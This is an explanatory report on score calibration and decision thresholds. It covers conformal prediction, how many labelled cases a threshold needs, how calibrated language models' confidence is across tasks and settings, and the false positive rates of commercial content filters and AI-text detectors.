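Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap, such as women, people over 65, and women over 65. An algorithm finds a group and a range of scores where the average score differs from the observed frequency, adjusts those scores, and repeats until no large difference is left. The scores then stay calibrated when the mix of groups changes, as long as each group behaves as it did before. This protects only groups that are on the list and have enough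 labelled cases. It also can't help if a new camera makes images worse for everyone.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Fixing calibration within groups can leave error rates very unequal. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that calibration within groups and equal error rates are generally incompatible when true cases are more common in one group than another.

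The core of the argument is short. Suppose the scores are calibrated in each group, so that a group's average score equals its share of true cases, p. Suppose also that true cases get the same average score, a, in every group, and false cases the same average score, b. Then in each group

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, or p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − a).

The right-hand side of the second equation is the same for every group, so p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every true case scores 1 and every false case scores 0.

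Thresholds have the same problem. The system in the table gives everyone a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. Both scores are calibrated in both groups, and the policy acts on a score of 0.8.

| Group of 1,000 | True cases | Scored 0.8 | False positives | False positive rate | Missed true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 500 | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| Group B | 320 | 200 | 40 | 6% | 50% |

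An innocent person in group A is more than three times as likely to trigger an alert as an innocent person in group B, and the system misses half the true cases in group B. People who receive the alerts will see no bias, because an alert is right 80% of the time in both groups.

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica objected that COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, gave high scores more often to Black defendants who did not reoffend than to white defendants who did not. The software's maker replied that a given score was equally predictive for Black and white defendants, which can be true even if ProPublica's claim is also true.

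### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate. Suppose an operator has 99 labelled cases from the place of use. For each case, the operator records the score the model gave the right answer, then ranks the 99 scores from highest to lowest. The 90th score becomes the threshold. For a new case, the system keeps every answer that scores at or above the threshold.

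If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below the threshold at most 10% of the time. This holds even if the scores are uncalibrated and the model's inner workings are unknown. NIST set its threshold for aircraft boarding in much the same way, by taking the score at a chosen rank.

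A system can act when its list of possible answers contains only one, and refer the case to a person otherwise. But the 10% error limit applies to all cases together. If half the lists contain a single answer, and the longer lists always include the right one, up to 20% of the single answers can be wrong. The limit is also an average over groups, so the error rate can exceed 10% in some of them. An operator can set a separate threshold for each group, but then needs labelled cases from each.

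Conformal prediction's guarantee no longer holds if new cases differ from the labelled ones. The operator can combine the method with weighting or the label-shift correction, but then depends on the assumptions behind those repairs.

### How many labelled cases a threshold needs

The 10% in the example is also an average over all the samples of 99 that the operator might have drawn. For any one sample, the real error rate will often be anywhere from 7% to 13%. To be confident about a particular threshold, an operator can test it on fresh cases.

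If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)^n. To rule out an error rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be below 5% at e = 0.1. Since 0.9^28 is 5.2% and 0.9^29 is 4.7%, the smallest sufficient sample is 29 cases with no errors.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
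| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

These are minimum sample sizes. A system with a true error rate of 5%, well under a 10% limit, would get through 29 cases without an error only 23% of the time. An operator who expects a few errors should plan a larger sample from the start, because adding cases until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level. Trying many thresholds on one sample and keeping the best has a similar effect.

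The kind of cases the operator needs also depends on which error they want to limit. They need labels for accepted answers to limit the share of those that are wrong, and they need true cases, which may be rare, to limit the share of those that the system misses. If 5% of cases are true, someone must label about 580 cases to find 29 true ones, and about 60,000 to find 3,000.

Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% in each of six groups takes about 18,000 error-free cases in total if each group needs its own sample. Checking many groups also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. If ten groups all had an error rate of exactly 10%, the chance that at least one would pass a test requiring 29 error-free cases is about 38%. Requiring 51 error-free cases from each group would bring that chance below 5%.

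### Why unlabelled data can't certify a threshold

Labels cost money, while a deployed system produces inputs and scores for nothing. It would be convenient to check a threshold with those alone.

Suppose two offices use the same system to sort identical complaints, so the scores are also identical. Each office accepts the 1,000 answers that score 0.9 or above. In one office, 950 of those answers are right. In the other, which recently changed its rules about which complaints count as urgent, only 600 are right. Any check that uses only the complaints and the scores will give the same result in both offices, however many unlabelled complaints it includes, so if the threshold passes in the first office, it also passes in the second.

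Repairs that work without new labels avoid this problem by assuming that one of the offices can't exist. Under covariate shift, the same complaint has the same right answer everywhere, which rules out the second office. Label shift also rules it out if true and false cases must look as they did before. Either assumption may be reasonable for a particular change, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the unlabelled data.

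Unlabelled data can sometimes disprove the label-shift assumption. Under label shift, the distribution of scores after deployment must be a mixture of the original distributions for positive and negative cases. If no mixture fits, something besides the proportion of positive cases has changed. A good fit doesn't prove the assumption, because other changes can produce the same distribution of scores.

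Monitoring inputs for change is useful for a similar reason, but it can raise false alarms and miss real problems. Dong and colleagues prove that scores can stay calibrated when the inputs shift, so an alarm may be false. In the second office, the inputs never changed, so monitoring them would not raise an alarm. Labeling a few answers would reveal the problem quickly. Among 29 randomly chosen accepted answers, the expected number of errors is one or two in the first office and about twelve in the second.

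## Language models' confidence in their answers on new tasks

Companies often use a language model for a task before anyone has labelled any answers. They then rely on a confidence score from the model or its provider. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its answer, a percentage it generates when prompted, or how often it gives the same answer when the question is repeated.

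### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter is a natural confidence score. For longer answers, developers usually average the token probabilities over the text, but that average partly depends on wording. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia may put nearly all its probability on answers that name Canberra but split it between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so each version looks doubtful.

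A language model can generate a percentage for its confidence in a whole answer, but this percentage is generated text and may not match the model's accuracy. Users can also measure agreement by running the same question several times with some randomness and counting how many answers match. This shows how consistently the model gives an answer, but a model that makes the same mistake every time still scores 100%.

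*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compares these sources on nine small open reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It uses two sets of maths problems and three sets of general and science questions. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

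| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 19.7% | 0.66 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 29.6% | 0.62 |
| Stated percentage | 26.8% | 0.64 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 9.0% | 0.84 |

Zollo and colleagues tried ten ways of asking a model for its confidence as a percentage and kept the best. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 20% and 23% for all ten, so better wording probably wouldn't have helped much. Measuring agreement among the model's responses worked far better, but it required a hundred full responses per question. With free-text answers, a person or program must also judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

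Any customer can ask a commercial model for a percentage or repeat a question, because both methods need only text. Access to token probabilities, or their logarithms (logprobs), depends on the provider. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message expected from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that those two models returned logprobs with reasoning switched off, but not when the request also fixed the output format, as programs that classify documents often do. Google's interface did not provide them for Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to *Get logprobs at output token level*.

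These are users' reports about older models, so a customer should check what a current model returns before basing a policy on it. Customers can also lose the score when they upgrade. One company had to stop using token probabilities when it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and asked in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* what else it could use as a confidence score.

### Frontier models in 2026

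In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated after its initial training but less so after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Customers can infer little from either result about today's reasoning models, which go through far more post-training.

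OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the summer of 2026, had a much larger gap between confidence and accuracy in one test than in another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models whether portraits were real or AI-made. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, while Llama 4 Maverick, an older open model, averaged 87.5% confidence and 58.3% accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence scores fell between 90 and 100, so a threshold of 90 would have accepted almost every answer, and nearly one in five would have been wrong. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same questions, and mildly overconfident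 when the test buried the relevant evidence.

The third result is much worse. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance was 61.7%, and it settled 10.3%. Letting the model choose its own problems favours problems where it overestimates its chances, so the gap might be smaller on a list chosen by someone else. But a confidence threshold selects cases in the same way, so a research group that paid only for attempts the model rated at 50% or more would have got these results.

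The individual probabilities were also of little use for choosing among the conjectures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The model scored 0.351. It would have scored about 0.357 if it had stated 61.7% for every conjecture, and about 0.092 if it had stated 10.3% for every one.

GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by roughly 0 points on portraits and by roughly 16 and 51 points on the other two tasks. A customer who had checked the model only on portraits would have had no warning about the others. The portrait result also compares only averages, which can hide overconfidence in some answers and underconfidence in others.

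Changing to another model of the same generation can matter as much. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.367 for the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The Flash-Lite score is worse than that of Google's previous generation and worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50%. Within the GPT-5 family, the low reasoning setting scored 0.141 and the standard one 0.117. Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so these differences are not purely about calibration, but a customer who switches to save money may get both worse answers and less reliable confidence scores.

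### Calibrated on one subject, used on another

Zollo and colleagues also tested whether calibration holds on new questions. Their method needs no labels. The language model answers each calibration question twice, and a program records whether the answers agree. If they agree 70% of the time when the token score is near 0.9, the program turns a score of 0.9 into a confidence of 0.7. A more elaborate version first trains a small model to predict agreement from the language model's internal state. Both versions assume that agreement tracks correctness, which can't be checked without labels.

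The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) when the calibration and test questions come from the same set, and when they come from different sets in the same broad field.

| Score | Maths, same set | Maths, other set | Questions, same set | Questions, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, unadjusted | 10.2% | 10.1% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated | 4.5% | 14.0% | 9.4% | 18.0% |
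| Trained score, recalibrated | 4.6% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 15.7% |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 3.7% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 14.1% |

On general questions, a correction fitted to earlier questions still worked much better than none. On maths, a correction to the token probabilities more than halved the error on the problem set it was fitted to. Applying it to a different set increased the error, even though both sets contain maths word problems. Confidence based on agreement among 100 answers had no correction to transfer, because it uses no calibration data.

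Changing the language made less difference. Zollo and colleagues split eight languages into two groups, such as Romance languages and the rest, then calibrated on one group and tested on the other. The trained score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.6%, compared with 13.5% for unadjusted token probabilities. All eight languages are widely spoken, so this is weak evidence about languages with little training text.

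Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. Each model states its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. Training rewards the first figure for being close to the share of several attempts that succeed, and the second for being close to 100% if that particular answer is right or 0% if it is wrong. Both rewards shrink with the square of the error, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success.

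Finlay and colleagues then tested the models on three other kinds of question: GPQA (hard multiple-choice science), TriviaQA (trivia), and SimpleQA (short factual questions, of which the models answered only about 5% correctly). These are the ECEs for the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters.

| Further training on maths | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 24.8% | 29.8% | 88.7% |
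| Reward for right answers only | 16.2% | 40.0% | 41.8% | 94.2% |
| Confidence stated only before reasoning | 2.3% | 19.0% | 18.3% | 75.6% |
| CALIBER | 2.2% | 2.5% | 11.1% | 39.9% |

Training that rewarded only correct answers made calibration worse on every dataset, which supports the view that post-training causes overconfidence. The benefits of CALIBER's training carried over almost fully to GPQA and partly to TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, the model had an ECE of 39.9% and an accuracy of 4.9%, so its stated confidence averaged about 45%. That is much better than a model that is nearly certain of everything, but it is still about nine times the model's accuracy.

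The third row shows that a good calibration result on the training task can be uninformative. That model was right on 83% of the maths problems, but its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Adding accuracy to ECE suggests that its stated confidence also averaged about 80% on each of the other three sets, whether it was right 60% of the time or 5%. The model had apparently learned its average maths score and repeated it.

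Results on maths could also mislead a developer choosing between training methods. For the smaller model, a variant with the two training targets swapped had a lower ECE than CALIBER on maths, 2.4% against 2.8%. On SimpleQA, the variant's ECE was higher, 52.9% against 29.6%.

### Letting errors through or blocking everything

Calibration error is an average over all scores, but a policy depends on how accurate the answers above one threshold are. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested thresholds directly on three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The score was the probability the model gave to its chosen option in a multiple-choice question. They used labelled questions to pick the most lenient threshold that should, with 95% confidence, keep the error rate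 among accepted answers at or below 10%.

A threshold can fail in two ways on new questions. When Salem and colleagues set it on easy questions and applied it to hard ones, Qwen answered some of the hard questions and got 23% of those wrong. When they set it on hard questions and applied it to easy ones, it blocked every answer. A threshold set on the easy questions would have accepted all of them with an error rate of 0.8%. (In the second case the model's own scores defined which questions were hard, which makes such a clean result more likely.)

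If a system blocks every answer, its operator will notice within hours, without labeled data. Excess errors are much harder to spot because the system keeps answering at a normal rate and somebody has to check the answers. Blocking is therefore safer, but it also creates pressure to lower the threshold without evidence, as happened with the British police's face searches in 2024.

A fairly small change in the mix of questions made error rates exceed the set limit more often. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. Over 500 random trials, Qwen's average error rate was 9.9%, just inside the limit, but its error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. Without the change in mix, it did so in 11% of trials, already more than the intended 5%. Picking the best of 100 candidate thresholds on one small sample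 may explain part of that excess. When difficulty was defined by another model's scores, the three models exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials.

Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty almost eliminated these failures for Qwen and Llama. In the paper's follow-up, however, the full method, which adds fallback thresholds for small groups, answered only 35% of Qwen's questions under the harder mix. A single threshold strict enough to answer the same share protected the groups equally well, so most of the protection came from answering fewer questions. The separate thresholds did help to find a safe level automatically, whereas setting the single threshold required knowing in advance how many questions to answer.

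### How many local examples a moved threshold needs

Salem and colleagues next moved thresholds from MMLU-Pro, a hard set with ten options per question, to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions with four. Llama answered 29% of the ARC questions with the MMLU-Pro threshold, compared with about 70% with a threshold set on ARC. Qwen and Gemma answered none, because no threshold met the 10% limit on MMLU-Pro, where both models got more than half of the questions wrong.

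For Llama, the table shows the share of ARC questions answered as the number of labelled ARC examples grew.

| Labelled ARC examples | ARC examples only | Added to MMLU-Pro examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 29% |
| 25 | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 56% | 36% |
| 250 | 68% | 39% |
| 500 | 70% | 42% |

Twenty-five examples could not have been enough, because ruling out a 10% error rate takes at least 29 cases without an error. With 100 local examples, the system answered more than half the questions, and going beyond 250 added little. The old examples helped only when local ones were very scarce. With 100 or more local examples, adding old examples made the system block questions it could have answered within the error limit.

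In a second pair, thresholds were transferred from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, two sets of questions without answer options. The system answered no questions, however many local examples it had. Salem and colleagues conclude that thresholds can't transfer between such tasks. But 500 TriviaQA examples alone also failed to produce a usable threshold, so the transfer can't be the only problem. Either the models were too inaccurate on TriviaQA, or their scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough. More labels from the same task may not fix that, in which case the operator would need a better model, a better score or a looser limit.

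Wrong calibration labels can also cause a model to withhold nearly all its answers. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, the share of questions Qwen answered fell from 85% to 57%. When they flipped 10%, it fell to 9%. If one label in ten is wrong, even a perfect set of answers appears to have a 10% error rate, so hardly any threshold can meet the error limit. A company that has another language model grade its calibration answers should expect some of this effect from grading mistakes.

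### A new prompt or a new setting

A customer can invalidate a threshold by changing only the prompt. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen with an ordinary prompt, then changed the prompt. Rewording it in formal academic language made almost no difference, but asking the model to reason step by step made a large difference. The table converts their percentages into counts per 1,000 questions.

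| Prompt and threshold | Answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, its own threshold | 869 | 63 |
| Reasoning prompt, old threshold | 674 | 137 |
| Reasoning prompt, new threshold | 360 | 24 |

Salem and colleagues explain that reasoning spreads the model's probability more widely. That would explain why the number of answers fell, but not why the number of wrong ones doubled, which suggests that the scores also became less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. A new threshold brought the error rate back to 6.7% but removed nearly half the answers. An operator who tracked only the number of answers would have thought the old threshold had become stricter, although it was letting through twice as many errors.

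Some changes to how a model runs are not visible in the prompt. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the model's numerical precision, which operators reduce to save memory, and its temperature, the divisor that temperature scaling adjusts. They used conformal prediction to set thresholds, aiming for lists of answers that include the right one 90% of the time.

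Suppose three options have raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the second is right. The right answer's probability is 0.24 at a temperature of 2 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 therefore keeps the right answer at the first temperature and drops it at the second, although the model and the question are the same.

Eight small models ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Their thresholds were set either at those same settings or at one of eleven other combinations of precision and temperature. The table shows how often the list of answers kept the right one, averaged over the models.

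| Question set | Threshold from same settings | From other settings, average | From other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90% | 64% | 51% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 83% | 79% |
| DBpedia | 90% | 86% | 83% |

No setting was reliably safe. For one Qwen model sorting DBpedia entries into 14 categories, thresholds from other settings kept the right answer 95% of the time when the model ran at a temperature of 0.5, but 57% of the time on average across all four temperatures.

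Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate a threshold for every setting that might occur and use the most cautious one, which is the largest. They score each answer by its distance from certainty, so a larger threshold keeps less probable answers as well as every answer that the correct setting's threshold would have kept. The guarantee then holds at every setting the operator calibrated, but does not extend to others.

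This remedy also makes the lists of possible answers longer. With the model at 4-bit precision and results averaged over temperatures, the lists for MMLU-Pro grew from between 6 and 8 of the ten options to about 9. For CommonsenseQA, which has five options, they grew from between 1.4 and 2.6 answers to between 2.7 and 4.5, depending on the model. For one Gemma model on DBpedia, they grew from 3.5 of the 14 categories to 12. A list of 12 out of 14 categories nearly always includes the right one, but it is almost useless. If the system acts only when one answer remains and refers everything else to a person, the remedy can turn a threshold that allows too many errors into one that refers nearly every case.

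A company that runs its own model can avoid the problem by recalibrating whenever it changes a setting, but a customer of a commercial service may not know that anything has changed. In the forum thread on GPT-5.2, a user couldn't tell whether OpenAI's newer models applied the customer's temperature setting or silently ignored it.

### Stating the target in the question

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose putting the threshold into the instructions. Most tests give a model no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer, so guessing always pays. Under the proposal, the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and the marking makes this the best strategy. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the target. If the model's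 chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

A customer could ask for a confidence threshold of 95% on medical questions and 60% on film recommendations without knowing the model's internal scale. The threshold would have the same stated meaning for every model and task, which no raw score has. Testing a model at several thresholds would also show whether its behaviour changes with the stakes.

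Models can partly follow instructions to answer only above a stated confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. Without a stated threshold, it declined only when its confidence was below about 39%. Training a model to follow a confidence target precisely is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method, by Wu and colleagues, that did not teach models to behave differently for different targets, and proposes a replacement.

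Stating a target gives the model no new information about its own accuracy. A model that is 98% confident and right 82% of the time would answer nearly every question at a target of 90%, and 18% of its answers would be wrong. The customer would still need labelled answers from the new task to discover that error rate. Correcting it would also be harder than with a score if the model returns only answers and refusals, because the customer would have to rerun all of last month's cases to try a stricter threshold on them.

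## Provider scores for filtering and detecting text

Some systems score text that people write or submit, rather than a model's own answers. A content filter scores how likely a post is to be hateful, sexual or violent. An AI-text detector scores how likely an essay is to have come from a language model. Platforms and universities rent these systems over the internet and often choose the threshold themselves. If the threshold doesn't suit the people whose text is scored, they may delete harmless posts or accuse honest students.

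### What providers say about their scores

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free filter, describes a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories. Each score is "the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category". The guide suggests no threshold and tells developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. The filter also returns a yes-or-no flag based on a threshold that the guide doesn't state. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a customer posted the scores of an image that the filter had flagged for violence at 0.35, which is below the 0.5 threshold a developer might assume.

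It is unclear whether these scores are probabilities. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a forum thread, quotes older OpenAI documentation warning that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The current guide omits the warning, and *OpenAI Moderation*, Mozilla.ai's page on using the filter, calls the scores "calibrated". OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a summary of precision over all thresholds for each category, from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content, but no error rate at any particular threshold, so it doesn't settle the question.

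In *How to select thresholds*, Unitary, another filtering company, calls its scores uncalibrated and warns that a score of 0.7 for a Confederate flag doesn't mean the same as 0.7 for Pepe the Frog. It recommends that customers use labelled examples from their own service to set a separate threshold for each class.

### Four collections of text at one threshold

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial filters in 2024 on English texts from four research collections. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments and HateXplain contains short posts, and both include openly hateful examples. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implied prejudice, and ToxiGen is partly machine-written. The table shows the share of harmless texts that each filter flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

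| Filter | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes Perspective, also published Civil Comments. Jigsaw reports an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data, and Hartmann and colleagues got 0.97 on Civil Comments. But Perspective flagged 42% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, which a customer relying on those figures would not have expected.

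On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged almost no harmless texts but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Its AUROC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts with a moderate increase in false positives. On SBIC, it missed 55% of hateful texts and flagged 22% of harmless ones. Its AUROC there was 0.74, so moving the threshold would mostly have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

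Error rates also depended on who the text was about. Google's filter flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of them were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless texts. Hartmann and colleagues also swapped terms for majority and minority groups without changing the rest of the sentence. Swapping in "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, enough to lift a harmless sentence from 0.4 to above the threshold.

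Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of African American English were associated with offensive language in hate-speech data and in the classifiers trained on them. Hartmann and colleagues attributed between 1% and 7% of the false positives they reviewed to dialect, depending on the filter. Those figures don't give the error rate for people who write in a dialect, which also depends on how many of the harmless texts were in dialect.

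The test covered only English. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies, including work on Hindi and Arabic, that often found worse performance in other languages. OpenAI says its current filter is more accurate than the previous one across forty languages, but its information for developers gives no error rate for any of them. A platform whose users write in Hindi would have to measure the error rate on its own.

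### Detectors' advertised false positive rates

Turnitin, whose software universities use to check for plagiarism, advertises a false positive rate below 1% for its AI-text detector. The figure covers only documents that the detector marks as more than 20% AI-written. According to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), Turnitin checked this rate on 800,000 papers that predate GPT models. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin puts the rate at 4% for individual sentences and declined to make the detector available for testing.

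K-12 Dive reported in 2023 that 9.6% of the first 38.5 million submissions, or about 3.7 million, were above the 20% mark. A false positive rate of 1% would produce at most 385,000 wrong flags, so up to about one flag in ten could have been wrong.

As with face recognition alerts, precision depends on how common true cases are, and universities rarely know how many students use AI. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* cites a calculation by Bassett and colleagues for a detector that flags 90% of AI-written papers and 1% of human-written ones. A flag is right 48% of the time if one paper in a hundred is AI-written, and 96% of the time if twenty in a hundred are.

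Independent tests of other commercial detectors mostly found low false positive rates on older writing. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors on 495 passages published before 2022 by 99 established authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages. Its false positive rate was about 10% for fiction and 1% for blogs and scientific papers. Pangram and GPTZero also produced no false positives on 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026).

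Epoch AI found no false positives in five passages from each of 99 authors. If the passages were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. But passages by the same author may be alike, so the test can't rule out that up to 3% of such writers would trigger a false positive. Professional authors may also write quite differently from students.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested the same three products on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. They used those same passages to choose the best threshold for each detector and genre, which favours the detectors. Pangram's false positive rate was at most 0.75% in any genre, and the other two reached just over 2% on short reviews. Originality.ai flagged only 0.25% of excerpts from old novels, compared with 10% of fiction in Epoch AI's test. The threshold can't explain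 the difference, because it was just 0.003 for novels and a higher one would have flagged fewer excerpts. More likely, the detector handles novels from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, better than modern short fiction, or the product changed between the tests.

### Essays and applicants

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on cases closer to those universities face. They used applications to an American master's programme, including three years of essays from before ChatGPT could have played much part. Each applicant submitted five essays. These are the false positive rates for 2021.

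| Detector setting | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Pangram, "AI" only | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.6% | 7.2% |

The false-positive rate is roughly five times higher per applicant than per essay, because each essay adds another chance of error, just as a face search has more chances of a false match than a single comparison. The setting matters even more. An admissions office that treated Pangram's "mixed" verdict as misconduct would have wrongly suspected one applicant in fourteen.

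However, the results favour GPTZero at its strictest setting. By 2025 it flagged 56% of applicants, although the programme prohibited AI use. Even if the highest false positive rate from earlier years, 1.4%, had applied to everybody, only about one in forty flagged applicants would not have used AI. This assumes that people who write without AI still write as they did before 2023.

### Non-native writers

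The best-known evidence of unfairness is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which reappears in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. The misclassified essays used more predictable wording, which many detectors at the time treated as a sign of AI.

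Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or people who took the TOEFL or a similar test. GPTZero's strictest setting falsely flagged only about 30 applicants in the three earlier years, so chance could hide a modest gap, but a gap as large as the one in 2023 would have been obvious.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) reports much worse results for 13 open detectors. At a common threshold of 0.5, their false positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0% on about 105,000 documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT. But 0.5 has no special meaning for many of these detectors. GLTR, for example, flagged 99.9% of the documents. In *Who Writes What* (2025), which used a different collection, it flagged 99.3% of human texts at 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95.

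Park and colleagues had no native writers for comparison, so their results can't establish a gap between native and non-native writers. They do show that style alone changes scores. Professional human editing of the same documents raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

The difference may be smaller for autistic writers. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people as AI-generated, compared with 1.5% of posts from general forums. This is weak evidence about current products, which work differently. Also, some posters in the forums for autistic people were not autistic, and some in the general forums were.

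The recent studies tested different products, which probably explains much of their disagreement. A university can't assume that the 2023 findings apply to its detector, or that one detector's good results apply to another.

### Recent writing and permitted editing

Testers measured the low false positive rates almost entirely on old writing, because they can be confident that a person wrote it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) compared how often detectors flagged older and newer academic abstracts at a threshold of 0.5. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15. Of the 336 from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology.

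Some of the flagged abstracts were probably written with AI, so the flags aren't necessarily mistakes. If theologians' style alone triggered them, Pangram should also have flagged about 20 of the 74 older theology abstracts, but it flagged none. Either theologians now use AI more than chemists do, or their unaided writing has changed. The abstracts don't show which is true, so nobody can use them to calculate the current false positive rate.

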